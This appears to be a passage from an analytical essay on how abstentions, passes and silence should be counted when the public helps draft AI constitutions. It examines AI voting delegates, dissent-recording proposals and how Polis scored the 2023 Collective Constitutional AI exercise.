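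The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a simple neural network trained on the same profiles did slightly better than the language models, which suggests that the profiles contain too little information. A more basic limit is that every "abstainer" in the study had voted, since the researchers needed a real ballot to compare with the AI one. Residents who never voted may differ from these voters in ways that no profile records.

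Language models' votes can also depend on things that should not matter. In *LLM Voting*, an early test of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found that the voting method and the order of the options affected the models' choices.

### Delegates that learn from a person's own votes

If the same group votes many times, an AI delegate can learn from each member's voting record instead of a profile. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated this with "perpetual" voting rules, which give more influence to people who have often lost.

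Absence can distort such rules. Under one, every voter gains a unit of weight each round, and those who approved of the winner then lose some. If the organiser records absent people as approving of nothing, they lose none and return with far more weight than people who came every time.

Each simulation had 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. The options differed on five features, such as cost. An absent voter's delegate estimated from past votes how much that person cared about each feature and then voted accordingly. Without delegates, absences generally made influence less equal and left some voters waiting longer for a result they liked. With delegates, the results were usually close to those of full participation unless people missed more than about half of the rounds, which left the delegates too few past votes to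 learn from.

Shah and colleagues reject treating absence as tacit consent, because people may be ill or face barriers to taking part. But in their simulation, absence was unrelated to opinion and voters' priorities never changed. AI constitutions pose a further problem, because most members of the public who help write them take part only once and leave no record to learn from.

### Silence as deference

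All of these estimates depend on why people are silent. Some abstain because they think others know better. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) uses a mathematical model to show that this can be sensible even when voting takes no effort or expense.

Suppose two colleagues vote on which of two warnings, A or B, an AI system should give about a drug. Both want the safer one. The first has seen the test results and knows which it is. The second has not, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it is A. If the second colleague votes for A, 70% of the time the vote makes no difference, because the first colleague votes for A too. The other 30% of the time it cancels out the informed vote, and the coin toss that breaks the tie picks the worse warning half the time. Voting therefore creates a 15% chance of the wrong choice, which the second colleague could avoid by abstaining.

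The full model also includes partisans, who vote for one side whatever the facts. Uninformed voters then do best if some of them vote to offset the partisans, even against their own hunch, and the rest abstain. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) tested the model in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*. They gave useful information to only some members of each group, then had the group vote on which of two jars was the right one. Uninformed members tended to abstain, and when there were partisans, they voted to offset them, broadly as the model predicts.

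People who abstain for this reason have an opinion, but filling it in would defeat their purpose. If 10 informed people vote for B and 90 others abstain while leaning 70–30 towards A, filling in the missing votes makes the count 63 to 37 for A. The organiser should leave the 90 out of the total instead.

The argument works only when people want the same thing and some of them know better how to get it. That may be true of drug warnings, but it is much less clear who the informed voters would be on whether an AI model should take sides on abortion. An organiser can identify people who want to defer by offering the option "I accept what the others decide", but a statistical model cannot identify them from blank responses alone.

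### Silence from fear

Other people hide their opinion because they fear the consequences. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The term covers lying as well as keeping quiet, so some recorded yes votes may be false too. His evidence comes from a model and historical cases, including the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran imagines ten people who dislike their government to varying degrees. Each will oppose it publicly only once enough others do. One person will protest alone, two will join once 20% of the group is protesting, and the others need 30%, 40% and so on. Only the first person protests, because 10% is not enough for anyone else. If one of the two who needed 20% becomes slightly braver and needs only 10%, that person joins in. The protest then reaches 20%, which brings in the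 next person, and it keeps growing until nine of the ten are protesting.

Public opposition thus rises from 10% to 90%, although almost nobody's private opinion has changed. Kuran cites a survey after the East German revolution of 1989 in which about three-quarters of respondents said it had taken them completely by surprise.

His theory explains revolutions afterwards better than it predicts them, because nobody can observe private opinions directly. Researchers can sometimes estimate those opinions with a list experiment. A random half of respondents see three names and say only how many of those people they support. The other half see the same names plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.2 and 2.0, about 80% support the fourth person, although no respondent has said whether they do. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and Reuter, 2017) used this method to estimate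 that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in early 2015. That was within ten percentage points of the share who said so when asked directly, so fear of speaking out does not always hide a large opposition.

The "spiral of silence", in which people keep quiet because they think their view is unpopular, starts from the milder fear of isolation. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed it in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). To measure people's willingness to speak, she asked whether they would want to discuss a controversial subject if a stranger brought it up on a long train journey.

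Later studies found a real but usually small effect. *Perceived Support for One's Opinions and Willingness to Speak Out* (Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan, 1997) combined 17 surveys and found a correlation of about 0.05 between believing that others share one's opinion and being willing to voice it. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly.

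A correlation of 0.10 would mean, for instance, that 55% of people who think they are in the majority speak up, compared with 45% of those who think they are in the minority. If a group is evenly split but everyone believes that supporters are ahead, 55% of those who speak will be supporters. With a correlation of 0.34, the figure is 67%, so the group seems to have a two-thirds majority in favor.

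Fear could therefore change the result of a close vote, but it would rarely turn a small minority into a large majority. Reweighting by age or income does not correct for this effect if frightened people have the same age and income as confident ones. A secret ballot is a better remedy because it removes much of the reason to hide one's views. Organisers should also avoid showing people the running totals before they vote.

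### Silence from lack of means

Some people would have an opinion if they had more time, education or contact with politics. In *Silent Voices*, Berinsky (2004) studied Americans who answered "don't know" in opinion surveys about race, social welfare and war. He used one equation to predict whether a person would answer and another to predict what they would say, and he allowed the unmeasured influences on these two outcomes to be correlated. This let him estimate the opinions of people who had not answered.

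On social welfare, he found that poorer people and others inclined to support government programmes had more difficulty forming a definite opinion and so said "don't know" more often. The surveys therefore gave too much weight to opponents of a larger welfare state. On school integration, some white opponents apparently said "don't know" to avoid sounding racist, so the surveys overstated support.

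Berinsky's estimates depend on his equations and could change under different assumptions about what makes people answer. He did have some outside evidence, because a similar method came closer than the published polls to the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election, in which the black candidate, David Dinkins, won by much less than the polls had suggested.

If he is right, the same response can hide support on one question and opposition on another, so no fixed rule for counting "Pass / Unsure" in Polis will be accurate. An organiser would have to estimate the bias separately for each principle. Suppose one principle requires the model to explain benefit rules in plain language, and the people who most need this are the most likely to pass because they have never used such a system. A pass would then be weak evidence against the principle, and counting it as a no would penalise the people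 it is meant to help. Small delegations at the WTO also stay silent because they lack resources, and their absence makes a text easier to adopt.

Estimating silent people's views can reduce this bias, but it treats having no opinion as having an unstated one. Someone who has never thought about a principle may have no view of it, and the estimate then describes what similar people tend to think. Explaining the principle to that person and giving them time to consider it would serve them better.

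### Is a predicted vote a vote?

A person who votes reveals an opinion and also takes a side, knowing that the vote may count and that others may ask them to defend it. Even if a model correctly predicts that a woman who stayed at home would have said yes, nobody can claim that she approved the principle, because she never said so. If she stayed at home in protest, counting the prediction as her vote also overrides her decision not to vote. Majumdar and colleagues accept this point and say that their AI representatives are not meant for people who abstain deliberately, but an organiser often cannot tell who those people are.

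Meir adds that people who expect a computer to vote for them have less reason to think about the issues. He would accept machine voting for tuning a recommendation system or a car's safety settings, but not for budgets, schools or presidential elections, where taking part has value in itself. He would rather have software help people work out their own preferences. An AI constitution resembles both kinds of decision, since it adjusts a product but also settles how that product treats contested moral questions.

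Defenders of estimation can reply that they are measuring opinion, which does not require anyone to act. A developer that only wants advice can reasonably say that about 64% of the group would probably support a principle, and that the true figure could be as low as 56%. This estimate is more informative than the 73% support among those who answered. The developer should publish it alongside the votes without combining the two. If the vote is binding, only votes that people cast or authorised should count.

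People can authorise an AI delegate much as they appoint a human proxy. On *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform for deliberation between AI agents, each user's agent interviews them about their views and takes part when they are away. The user can inspect and correct the output at any time. Because the user chooses to appoint the agent, the objection is weaker here than against a prediction made without their knowledge. But a user who never checks the output is silent again, and that silence counts as approval only if it passes Simmons's tests.

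## The view that disagreement should be recorded instead of settled

The approaches described so far all produce a single text. A principle goes into the AI constitution or stays out, and a later reader cannot tell whether 95% of people supported it or 51%. A developer could instead record the disagreement in the constitution by printing the losing side's wording next to the winning side's.

Four researchers at the University of Southern Denmark propose recording disagreement in *Living constitutions*, using a Danish national AI model as their example. They argue that whoever revises the constitution next would then have an alternative text to consider. Recording a dispute is also more honest than implying agreement that does not exist, and it gives the losing group a reason to keep taking part. Outsiders could also check whether the same group loses every time, which they cannot do if the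 developer keeps only the winning texts.

### Settled, contested or underdetermined

Under the proposal, a committee, ideally of developers and citizens, discusses each provision and gives it one of three labels. A provision is "settled" if the discussion converges on a text and nobody raises a material objection. The researchers expect most provisions to be settled. They treat hard limits on what the model may do and commitments grounded in human rights as settled from the start.

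A provision is "contested" if people still disagree in good faith after discussing it and their disagreement corresponds to differences in social position. For each contested provision, the constitution contains a primary text and at least one minority text of equal standing, each with a note of who proposed it, why and at what stage.

A provision is "underdetermined" if the committee deliberately leaves a question for whoever interprets the constitution or deploys the model. The main example is a model that operates in several countries with conflicting laws. The constitution can require the model to obey whichever law applies and leave the details to be settled once someone knows where the model will be used. But a developer could use this label to keep an awkward decision for itself.

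Any participant or the committee can ask for contested status. They must show that the disagreement persists among well-informed people, that a group shares it and not just individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. A dispute over whether a model should discuss drug doses fails the last test if people disagree only about whether refusals prevent overdoses. The objection that neutrality about abortion is wrong would probably pass all three tests if, for example, a religious community shared it.

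The same objection from one person would fail, however good the argument, whereas a standards committee would have to answer it. It is also unclear what happens to a view that a third of the population holds but that follows no obvious social division, such as a belief about how people should treat animals. The committee should count people who share a moral view as a group, or it could call a very large disagreement settled.

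The researchers put the burden of proof on whoever asks for contested status, so that the status stays rare and the committee cannot use it to avoid hard decisions. Like the written explanations proposed at the WTO, this requirement is hardest on people with little time or expert help.

They also want the committee that writes the primary text to write the minority texts. They expect that a separate body would write systematically worse minority texts, and that a group could then lose an argument through poor drafting. Their rule guards against carelessness but not hostility, because the majority would be writing its opponents' case. The wording should at least require the minority's approval.

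The committee re-examines contested provisions at each scheduled review and relabels them as settled if the disagreement has gone. It can also make a minority text the primary one.

### Dissenting opinions in constitutional courts

The precedent for recording disagreement is the dissenting opinion, in which an outvoted judge publishes reasons for disagreeing. English-speaking countries have long accepted the practice. Courts in continental Europe traditionally kept their votes secret, on the theory that a judgment's authority came from unanimity, but most now allow dissents. Germany's constitutional court has allowed them since December 1970 (Klatt, 2023, *Das Sondervotum beim Bundesverfassungsgericht*). By 2020 only six EU countries still prohibited them in their highest courts (Saint-Hilaire and Sirota, 2020, *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions*).

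A dissent can later become law. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. According to a summary of a later case on FindLaw, he argued that a majority's traditional moral disapproval is not enough to justify a ban, and that the Constitution protects people's decisions about physical intimacy. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court struck down a similar Texas law, with Stevens now in the majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the Court's opinion, said that Stevens's analysis should have decided *Bowers*, according to ABA Journal. The dissent probably did not cause the change by itself, since public attitudes and the Court's membership had also changed, but it gave the new majority an argument to adopt.

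Dissents may also improve the decisions they criticise. *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts* (Šimáčková, 2021) cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who thinks dissents force the majority to reason more carefully. He also thinks they make the ruling more legitimate, because readers can see that the majority considered the alternatives. Critics fear that dissents weaken a court's authority, or that a judge who hopes for reappointment will use them to please politicians.

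Šimáčková, a Czech constitutional judge, helped write the Venice Commission's *Report on Separate Opinions of Constitutional Courts* (2018). She describes a Romanian judge whose dissents accused the majority of interfering with the rule of law. The court's president refused to publish them, and the court adopted a rule barring dissents from directly criticising its decisions. Partly because of such cases, the Commission recommends that courts publish every dissent together with the judgment. An AI constitution would need the same guarantee, especially if the majority drafts the minority texts.

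The Commission also advises judges to dissent only as a last resort, and to offer an alternative without calling the majority's solution poor. Saint-Hilaire and Sirota reply that a good dissent inevitably exposes weaknesses in the majority's reasoning, and that judges should not hold back for fear of making colleagues look bad.

### Dissenters who keep quiet

Recording dissent helps only people who voice it. Under the proposal, a provision counts as settled when nobody raises a material objection, so a dissenter's silence counts as agreement, much as it does at the WTO.

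The history of the US Supreme Court shows how much disagreement a norm of unanimity can hide. Justices were free to dissent in the nineteenth century, but from 1801 to 1940 they did so in only 8.4% of cases (Sunstein 2024). The rate was 13% under Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and 45% under Harlan Fiske Stone, who succeeded him in 1941. From 1941 to 2013, the rate averaged 60.5%. Sunstein thinks it rose because the norm of presenting a united front collapsed, not because the justices suddenly started to disagree much more.

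Private records support this explanation. In *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001) studied Chief Justice Morrison Waite's private records of the justices' votes from 1874 to 1888 and found disagreement behind publicly unanimous decisions. Cushman studied similar records from the 1920s in *Inside the Taft Court*. In major cases, justices who changed position after the private vote had most often dissented or passed at first, then joined the majority. James Clark McReynolds, who was famous for his bad temper, gave way most often.

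If judges with life tenure kept their disagreements private, members of the public who sit on a committee with a developer's staff may well do the same. The committee could reduce this problem by holding a secret ballot before it calls anything settled, and by publishing how many members voted yes, voted no, abstained or did not respond. It should not call a provision settled if a quarter vote no, even if nobody has spoken against it.

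### Leaving two options unranked

Disagreement can also be detected from people's votes, without asking for a label. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) describes a method for doing this, first presented at a workshop in 2024. Most voting methods put every option in order even if people are almost evenly split. This one ranks an option above another only if enough people agree. Otherwise it puts both in the same tier, which leaves open which is better.

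The organiser chooses a limit on dissent, τ, which must be below 50%. Option A can rank above option B only if

(people who prefer B + people with no recorded preference) ÷ everyone ≤ τ

Kadekodi and colleagues show that if the organiser treats a missing answer as "no preference", no later answer can overturn a ranking the method produces, so silence counts as possible disagreement.

Suppose 100 people compare three ways for a model to answer when someone asks whether eating meat is wrong. It could describe several views (A), decline to answer (B) or argue for one side (C). The organiser sets τ at 20%.

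| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No recorded preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 85 | 10 | 5 | A ranks above C |
| B and C | 82 | 12 | 6 | B ranks above C |
| A and B | 55 | 30 | 15 | Unranked |

A and B share the top tier, and C is below them. The developer can rule out C but cannot claim that the group prefers A to B, because 45 people did not say they prefer A. If the organiser raised τ to 45%, A would rank first, and the developer could publish the 45% figure to warn how many people the ranking might overrule.

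Suppose ten of the people who preferred A to C had not answered that question. Twenty-five people would then have no recorded preference for A over C. This exceeds the limit, so A and C would have to share a tier. A already shares one with B, so all three options would end up together, even though 82 people still prefer B to C.

The method thus protects silent dissenters, but it gives silence great influence over the result. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, a typical participant voted on about a quarter of the statements. If the software had chosen those statements at random, only about one participant in 16 would have voted on both statements in any given pair. The other 94% would count as possible dissenters, and the method could not rank anything. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical for such sparse data, so it suits a short list of options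 that nearly everyone has considered.

The tiered method's results were very stable on the five datasets tested. When 10% of the preferences were deleted at random, none of its rankings between tiers reversed, whereas one standard method reversed an average of 29.5% of its comparisons between 20 American law schools. The tiered method also shows that a complete ranking can rest on little agreement. It required a dissent limit of 48% to rank ten kinds of sushi from the preferences of 5,000 people.

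The researchers then used the method to train a small language model to detect toxic chatbot conversations. They combined the labels of five people and tested the model against the labels of 118 others. Its error rate was 40% or less for about 60% of those people. When the researchers used majority vote instead, the error rate was that low for about 20%. But random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so even the better model often disagreed with the people it was supposed to represent. The researchers also discarded every "unsure" label before training, so the test provides little evidence about how to treat a pass.

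### False claims of disagreement

A group that expects to lose has a reason to exaggerate how deep the disagreement goes. If an issue is recorded as contested, a faction with 10% support could get its own text into the constitution with the same standing as the majority's. A hostile group could also claim that everything is contested, just to obstruct the process.

*Living constitutions* tests this danger with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which simulated people follow fixed rules. The model has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee are developers, whom the researchers assume to be honest, and the rest are citizens drawn at random. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose provisions and 50 review existing ones and may claim that a provision is contested. The committee can deal with 20 items per round, and the rest wait.

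Each provision has a hidden status, either harmful or harmless, and 15% of provisions involve genuine disagreement. An honest committee member recognises harm 85% of the time and judges correctly whether disagreement is genuine 90% of the time. The committee accepts a proposal or a claim when at least half its members vote for it. Every ten rounds, it checks whether the contested provisions are still contested.

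The researchers varied the share of malicious citizens from 0% to 100% and ran each case 30 times. In a "capture" attack, malicious citizens propose mostly harmful provisions. In a "dilution" attack, they claim that every provision they review is contested. The process passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless.

| | No malicious citizens | Capture (average over all shares) | Dilution (average over all shares) |
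|---|---|---|---|
| Items waiting at the end | 465 | 444 | 2,737 |
| Harmless proposals adopted | 77% | 67% | 40% |
| Genuine claims granted | 82% | 83% | 46% |

The process passed in at least 95% of runs with up to 55% malicious citizens under capture and up to 80% under dilution. False claims therefore did less to fill the constitution with harmful provisions but crowded out the real ones. The committee was overloaded even when everyone was honest, because 20 new proposals per round used up its capacity. A larger committee budget or a separate queue for claims might help a lot. The organiser could also limit how many claims each person makes, though this would burden honest dissenters too.

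The committee's resistance to capture depends heavily on its honest developers. If every citizen were malicious, about 24 of the 25 citizens on the committee would vote for a harmful proposal, and about four of the 25 developers would join them by mistake, which is enough to pass it. If developers held three-quarters of the seats, the same proposal would get only about 18 votes. In the simulation, committees with that many developers kept out almost all harmful provisions, no matter how many citizens were malicious. When there were no developers and at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious, nearly everything the committee adopted was typically harmful.

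This is weak support for letting a company run the process, because the researchers assumed its staff were honest. They accept that giving developers more seats leaves citizens with less power. Their simulated malicious citizens also act independently, whereas participants in a real campaign would coordinate. The simulation has no separate social groups, so the researchers could not test whether a committee could tell a group's disagreement from an individual's. Nobody trained an AI model on the resulting constitutions.

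The simulation also provides little information about silent dissent. In it, an honest citizen who reviews a provision with genuine disagreement makes a claim only 70% of the time. The share of "genuine claims granted" leaves out disagreements that nobody reported, so a committee could score 100% and still miss many of them.

### What a model does with a contested provision

A judge can publish a dissent after the court has ruled, but a model has to respond to each user's request even when the relevant provision is contested. *Living constitutions* leaves the model's behaviour in such cases to the people who train and deploy it, and suggests three options.

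The model could present the range of reasonable views. This works well when someone asks whether abortion is wrong, since a good answer can explain several positions, but less well when the model has to act. Suppose a government office uses a model to check benefit claims, and people disagree about whether it should report suspected fraud without first asking the claimant to explain. The model can describe both positions, but it must still either report the claimant or wait for an explanation.

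The model could instead follow the primary text by default and offer the minority text as an alternative setting. A religious school might choose the minority text on abortion for the model its pupils use. This resembles the opt-outs governments negotiate in treaties, except that the school chooses for pupils who may disagree. In the benefits office, likewise, an official picks the setting, not the person under suspicion.

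Third, the model could refer the matter to a person, which the researchers think is often right for high-stakes public services. A caseworker could decide whether to report the claimant and answer for the decision. But the caseworker still has to take a side, and no organisation could afford to have staff settle every contested question in millions of ordinary conversations. If the model does nothing while it waits for a decision, the people who wanted it to do nothing temporarily get their way.

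A committee that records disagreement still needs a rule for choosing the primary text, because that text will govern most of what the model does. Defenders of the proposal can accept this. They promise the minority a text that others can read, use where it fits and adopt at the next review, which a constitution with only one text does not offer. The value of this depends partly on how soon the review comes. The Court took 17 years to accept Stevens's argument, and Texas was still convicting people under its law when the Court ruled.

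## How much the treatment of silence changes an AI constitution

The 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a good test of whether the treatment of silence changes the principles a developer trains its model on. It produced a complete constitution from about 38,000 votes, and Polis, the website that collected them, applies fixed rules to people who pass, leave early or never see a statement.

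### Who could vote

A survey company recruited the representative sample of 1,002 adults. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the organisers could not match the sample to the population by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools.

Two screening questions limited invitations to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The questions were added because people in trial runs without them were confused and wrote off-topic statements, according to Anthropic's 2023 blog post of the same title, *Collective Constitutional AI*.

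Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having talked about it in the past month. The filter probably excluded many people whom such systems would soon affect, and no rule for counting passes can recover their views.

The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, and participants wrote the rest. Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add a statement. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but someone who stopped after 20 votes usually could not propose anything.

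Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but that seems to be the average per submitted statement. The average per person is about 38.

### How 1,127 statements became 95 ideas

CIP moderated the statements by itself, using criteria agreed with Anthropic, and kept 275. It removed duplicates and anything hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible. It cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution alone could not give a chatbot the means to report anything. Models that work as agents can now send emails and file forms, so the statement would be a reasonable candidate today.

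Moderation therefore removed about three-quarters of the statements before the ranking. Many were duplicates, so a smaller share of the ideas was lost. But according to Gelauff, Polis does not tell people whether moderators accepted their statements, so an author who would have objected to a removal might never have known about it.

The organisers then ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, which is Polis's measure of support across opinion groups. For each group, Polis estimates the share of people who agree, and it multiplies the results:

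score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) ÷ (responses + 2)

Polis's algorithm found two groups. A score of 1 would mean that everyone in both groups agreed. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The votes didn't set a cutoff score for including statements, so the team had to choose one. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas too. The lowest-scoring statement they included scored 0.723, the score a statement gets if about 85% of each group agree with it. Huang and colleagues chose this length because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a document like the existing one. They acknowledge that they could have chosen a different threshold, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

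If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, some principles in the public constitution would have missed out with the same votes. The cut-off was also only 0.023 above the median, so a small change in how Polis counts votes could move a statement across it.

### What a pass does to the score

The "responses" in the formula include passes. A pass raises the denominator without raising the numerator, so it lowers the score as much as a disagree does. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the formula is meant to let even one small group united in opposition keep a statement from scoring well. A group whose members mostly pass can do the same without opposing the statement.

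Huang and colleagues took their score from Polis's developers, so they presumably counted passes the same way. They define the score using the probability that a group member votes "agree", which is consistent with that reading, but they don't specify how their code handled passes.

Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement that the model should explain benefit rules in plain language. In group A, 90 agree, 5 disagree and 5 pass. In group B, where few people have ever claimed benefits, 60 agree, 5 disagree and 35 pass. Polis estimates agreement at 91 ÷ 102, or 0.89, for group A and 61 ÷ 102, or 0.60, for group B. The product is 0.53, well short of 0.723.

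Some people who work with Polis have suggested that a pass should count half as much as a disagree. An organiser could also drop passes from the total, as Robert's Rules does with abstentions, or treat them as agreement, as the WTO treats silence. The table compares the results with those for a second statement, that the model should often remind people it is an AI. In each group, 87 people agree with that statement, 13 disagree and nobody passes.

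| How a pass counts | Explain benefit rules | Remind people it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| As a disagree (Polis) | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| As half a disagree | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Not at all | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| As an agree | 0.89 | 0.74 |

With a cut-off of 0.723, the statement about benefits fails under the first two conventions and passes under the last two, although the votes are the same.

Polis's ranking of the two statements is defensible. Across both groups, 174 people said they wanted the reminders and 150 said they wanted benefit rules in plain language, so the reminders should rank higher if only expressed support counts. But 26 people opposed the reminders and 10 opposed the plain-language rules, so an organiser who cares more about avoiding opposition would reverse the order. Dropping the passes also reverses it, and is the right choice if the people who passed would have agreed and disagreed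 in the same proportions as those who voted.

An organiser could ask the 35 people in group B who passed whether they agree with the statement. If 22 of them did, the statement would clear the cut-off even under Polis's own formula.

### How many principles would have changed?

The table overstates the effect in one respect. The organisers of the 2023 exercise were filling a fixed number of places, and 0.723 was the score of the last statement selected. If they had dropped all the passes, most scores would have risen, and the cut-off would have risen with them. A statement could then get in only by overtaking another, as the benefits statement does in the example. The effect therefore depends on whether some statements attracted many more passes than others.

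Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, but two of their figures allow a rough estimate of how common passes were. They scored how evenly each statement divided people, from 0 (everyone took the same side) to 1 (an even split), then multiplied each score by the share of responses that were not passes. This lowered the median only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that passes made up about a tenth or less of the responses to a typical statement. The estimate is approximate because the two medians may belong to different statements.

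If that is right, group B's 35 passes are unusual, and most of the public constitution would probably have stayed the same under a different convention. Its most popular principles certainly would have, because a statement that scored 0.96 had almost no passes or disagree votes to reinterpret. Statements near the cut-off are less certain, especially those on specialised subjects. Huang and colleagues have published the votes, so anyone can rerun the ranking with passes dropped and list the principles that enter or leave.

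Passing is more common in some other Polis conversations. Gelauff examined the first visits of about 113,000 participants in 118 conversations. The median participant passed on 9.5% of the statements they answered, but a quarter passed on at least 24.5%, and a tenth on at least 47.4%. An organiser who counts passes as disagreement therefore relies heavily on a minority who pass often.

Organisers could publish the ranking under two or three conventions for treating silence before they settle the text. Principles that are included under every convention need no further work. The others are good candidates for a follow-up question to the people who passed, or for the "contested" label that *Living constitutions* proposes.

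### Early passes can hide a statement

Passes also influence which statements later participants see, because Polis uses them to calculate each statement's priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × N]²

Here a is (agrees + 1) ÷ (responses + 2), and p is (passes + 1) ÷ (responses + 2). E measures how well the statement separates people with different opinions. N is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls towards 1 as responses come in.

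A disagree vote lowers a statement's priority by reducing a. A pass reduces a by the same amount but also reduces 1 − p, so it lowers the statement's priority more than a disagree does when Polis chooses what to show next. The table shows what happens if the first three people to see a statement all respond the same way and E stays the same.

| First three responses | a | 1 − p | Priority compared with three passes |
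|---|---|---|---|
| Three agrees | 0.8 | 0.8 | 256 times |
| Three disagrees | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 times |
| Three passes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A statement with no votes yet would have about 80 times the priority of the one with three passes. As Gelauff points out, a few early passes can keep a statement from being shown for a long time. If the first three people to see the statement about benefit rules pass because they have never claimed benefits, people who have claimed them may never get the chance to support it. Its few responses will also give it a low score.

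Polis's developers justify this rule in the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*. They take frequent passes as a sign that a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused, so showing it to more people would waste their time. Gelauff's data give this some support. He compared statements that moderators rejected with others in the same conversations that had received as many votes. The pass rate was 6.7 percentage points higher for the rejected statements, while the difference in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. Moderators thus seem to dislike many of the same statements as participants who pass.

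But a clear statement can also draw passes if most people know nothing about its subject. The developers acknowledge an active discussion about whether technical language makes participants pass on expert opinions. Three responses are far too few to tell a confusing statement from a specialised one. An organiser could avoid the problem by collecting, say, 30 responses to every statement before letting passes affect its priority.

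These priorities were in use during the 2023 exercise, but a bug disabled them from March 2025 to July 2026. A group that drafted a constitution on Polis in early 2026 therefore gave early passes much less influence than they had in Anthropic's exercise, probably without knowing it.

### Filling in the votes of people who never saw a statement

After moderation, the average participant in the 2023 exercise had voted on at most about 14% of the statements. For anyone who did not see a statement, Polis fills in the average of the votes that statement received. Small and colleagues code an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0.

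If 80 people agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 10 pass, its average is 0.7, counting agree as 1, pass as 0 and disagree as −1. Polis records 0.7 for everyone who never saw the statement and 0 for the ten who passed. When Polis maps people's opinions, someone who passes on a popular statement looks like a mild dissenter, and someone who never saw it looks typical. The developers want a pass to cover many meanings, but each calculation has to use only one. A pass counts as a midpoint in the grouping, as a disagree in the score and as something worse than a disagree in choosing what to show next.

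Filling in averages also makes people who voted on few statements look alike, because most of their record is averages. Polis corrects for this by moving each person away from the centre of the map, multiplying their distance from it by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this can overcorrect, because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first.

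The filled-in values affect only the groups. The score uses real responses, so it penalises a statement only indirectly when few people have seen it. The added 1 and 2 pull each group's estimate towards one half when responses are scarce. If nobody in one group has responded, the score cannot exceed 0.5, however much the other group likes the statement.

The score depends on where the algorithm draws the boundary between groups. In the example, if the agrees, disagrees and 35 passes had been split evenly between the two groups, each group would have had 75 agrees and the score would have been 0.56 instead of 0.53. The number of groups has a larger effect. Support of 85% in every group gives a score of 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five.

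That number is less certain than it may appear in a published report. Polis updates its groups continually as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. Gelauff recalculated the groups for 112 conversations using only the final votes, and got a different number of groups in 42 of them, usually a higher one. He does not claim that his results are more correct, and recommends that organisers do their own analysis once voting has ended.

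The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* illustrates a conversation with a chart of every vote, but the chart uses yellow for both "pass" and "did not see", so readers can't tell these two kinds of silence apart.

### People who leave early, and authors who never vote

Polis generally leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its groups because their position on the map would be mostly guesswork. A score that multiplies support across groups doesn't count people without a group, so someone who casts six votes and leaves has no direct effect on the ranking.

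The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls seven a "magic number" and says the threshold is sometimes stricter. Analysts who work with the data themselves can lower it to one. According to Gelauff, Polis makes exceptions for very small conversations and for people who answered every statement available to them.

The rule can exclude many people. At least a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer on their first visit, and only 8.5% returned for a second. Nearly 30% of these participants came from a single conversation held by a German political movement, so the share may be quite different elsewhere. It was probably much lower in the 2023 exercise, where participants cast about 38 votes on average.

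Someone who closes the page after reading six statements they find offensive has given a fairly clear response, but the groups will look the same as if that person had never taken part. An organiser can at least report how many people the threshold removed and whether they disagreed more often than those who stayed.

In one case Polis treats silence as assent. When a participant submits a statement, the software records an "agree" from that person without asking. This is usually a reasonable guess, but people can submit a statement to see how others react or to put an opponent's view to a vote.

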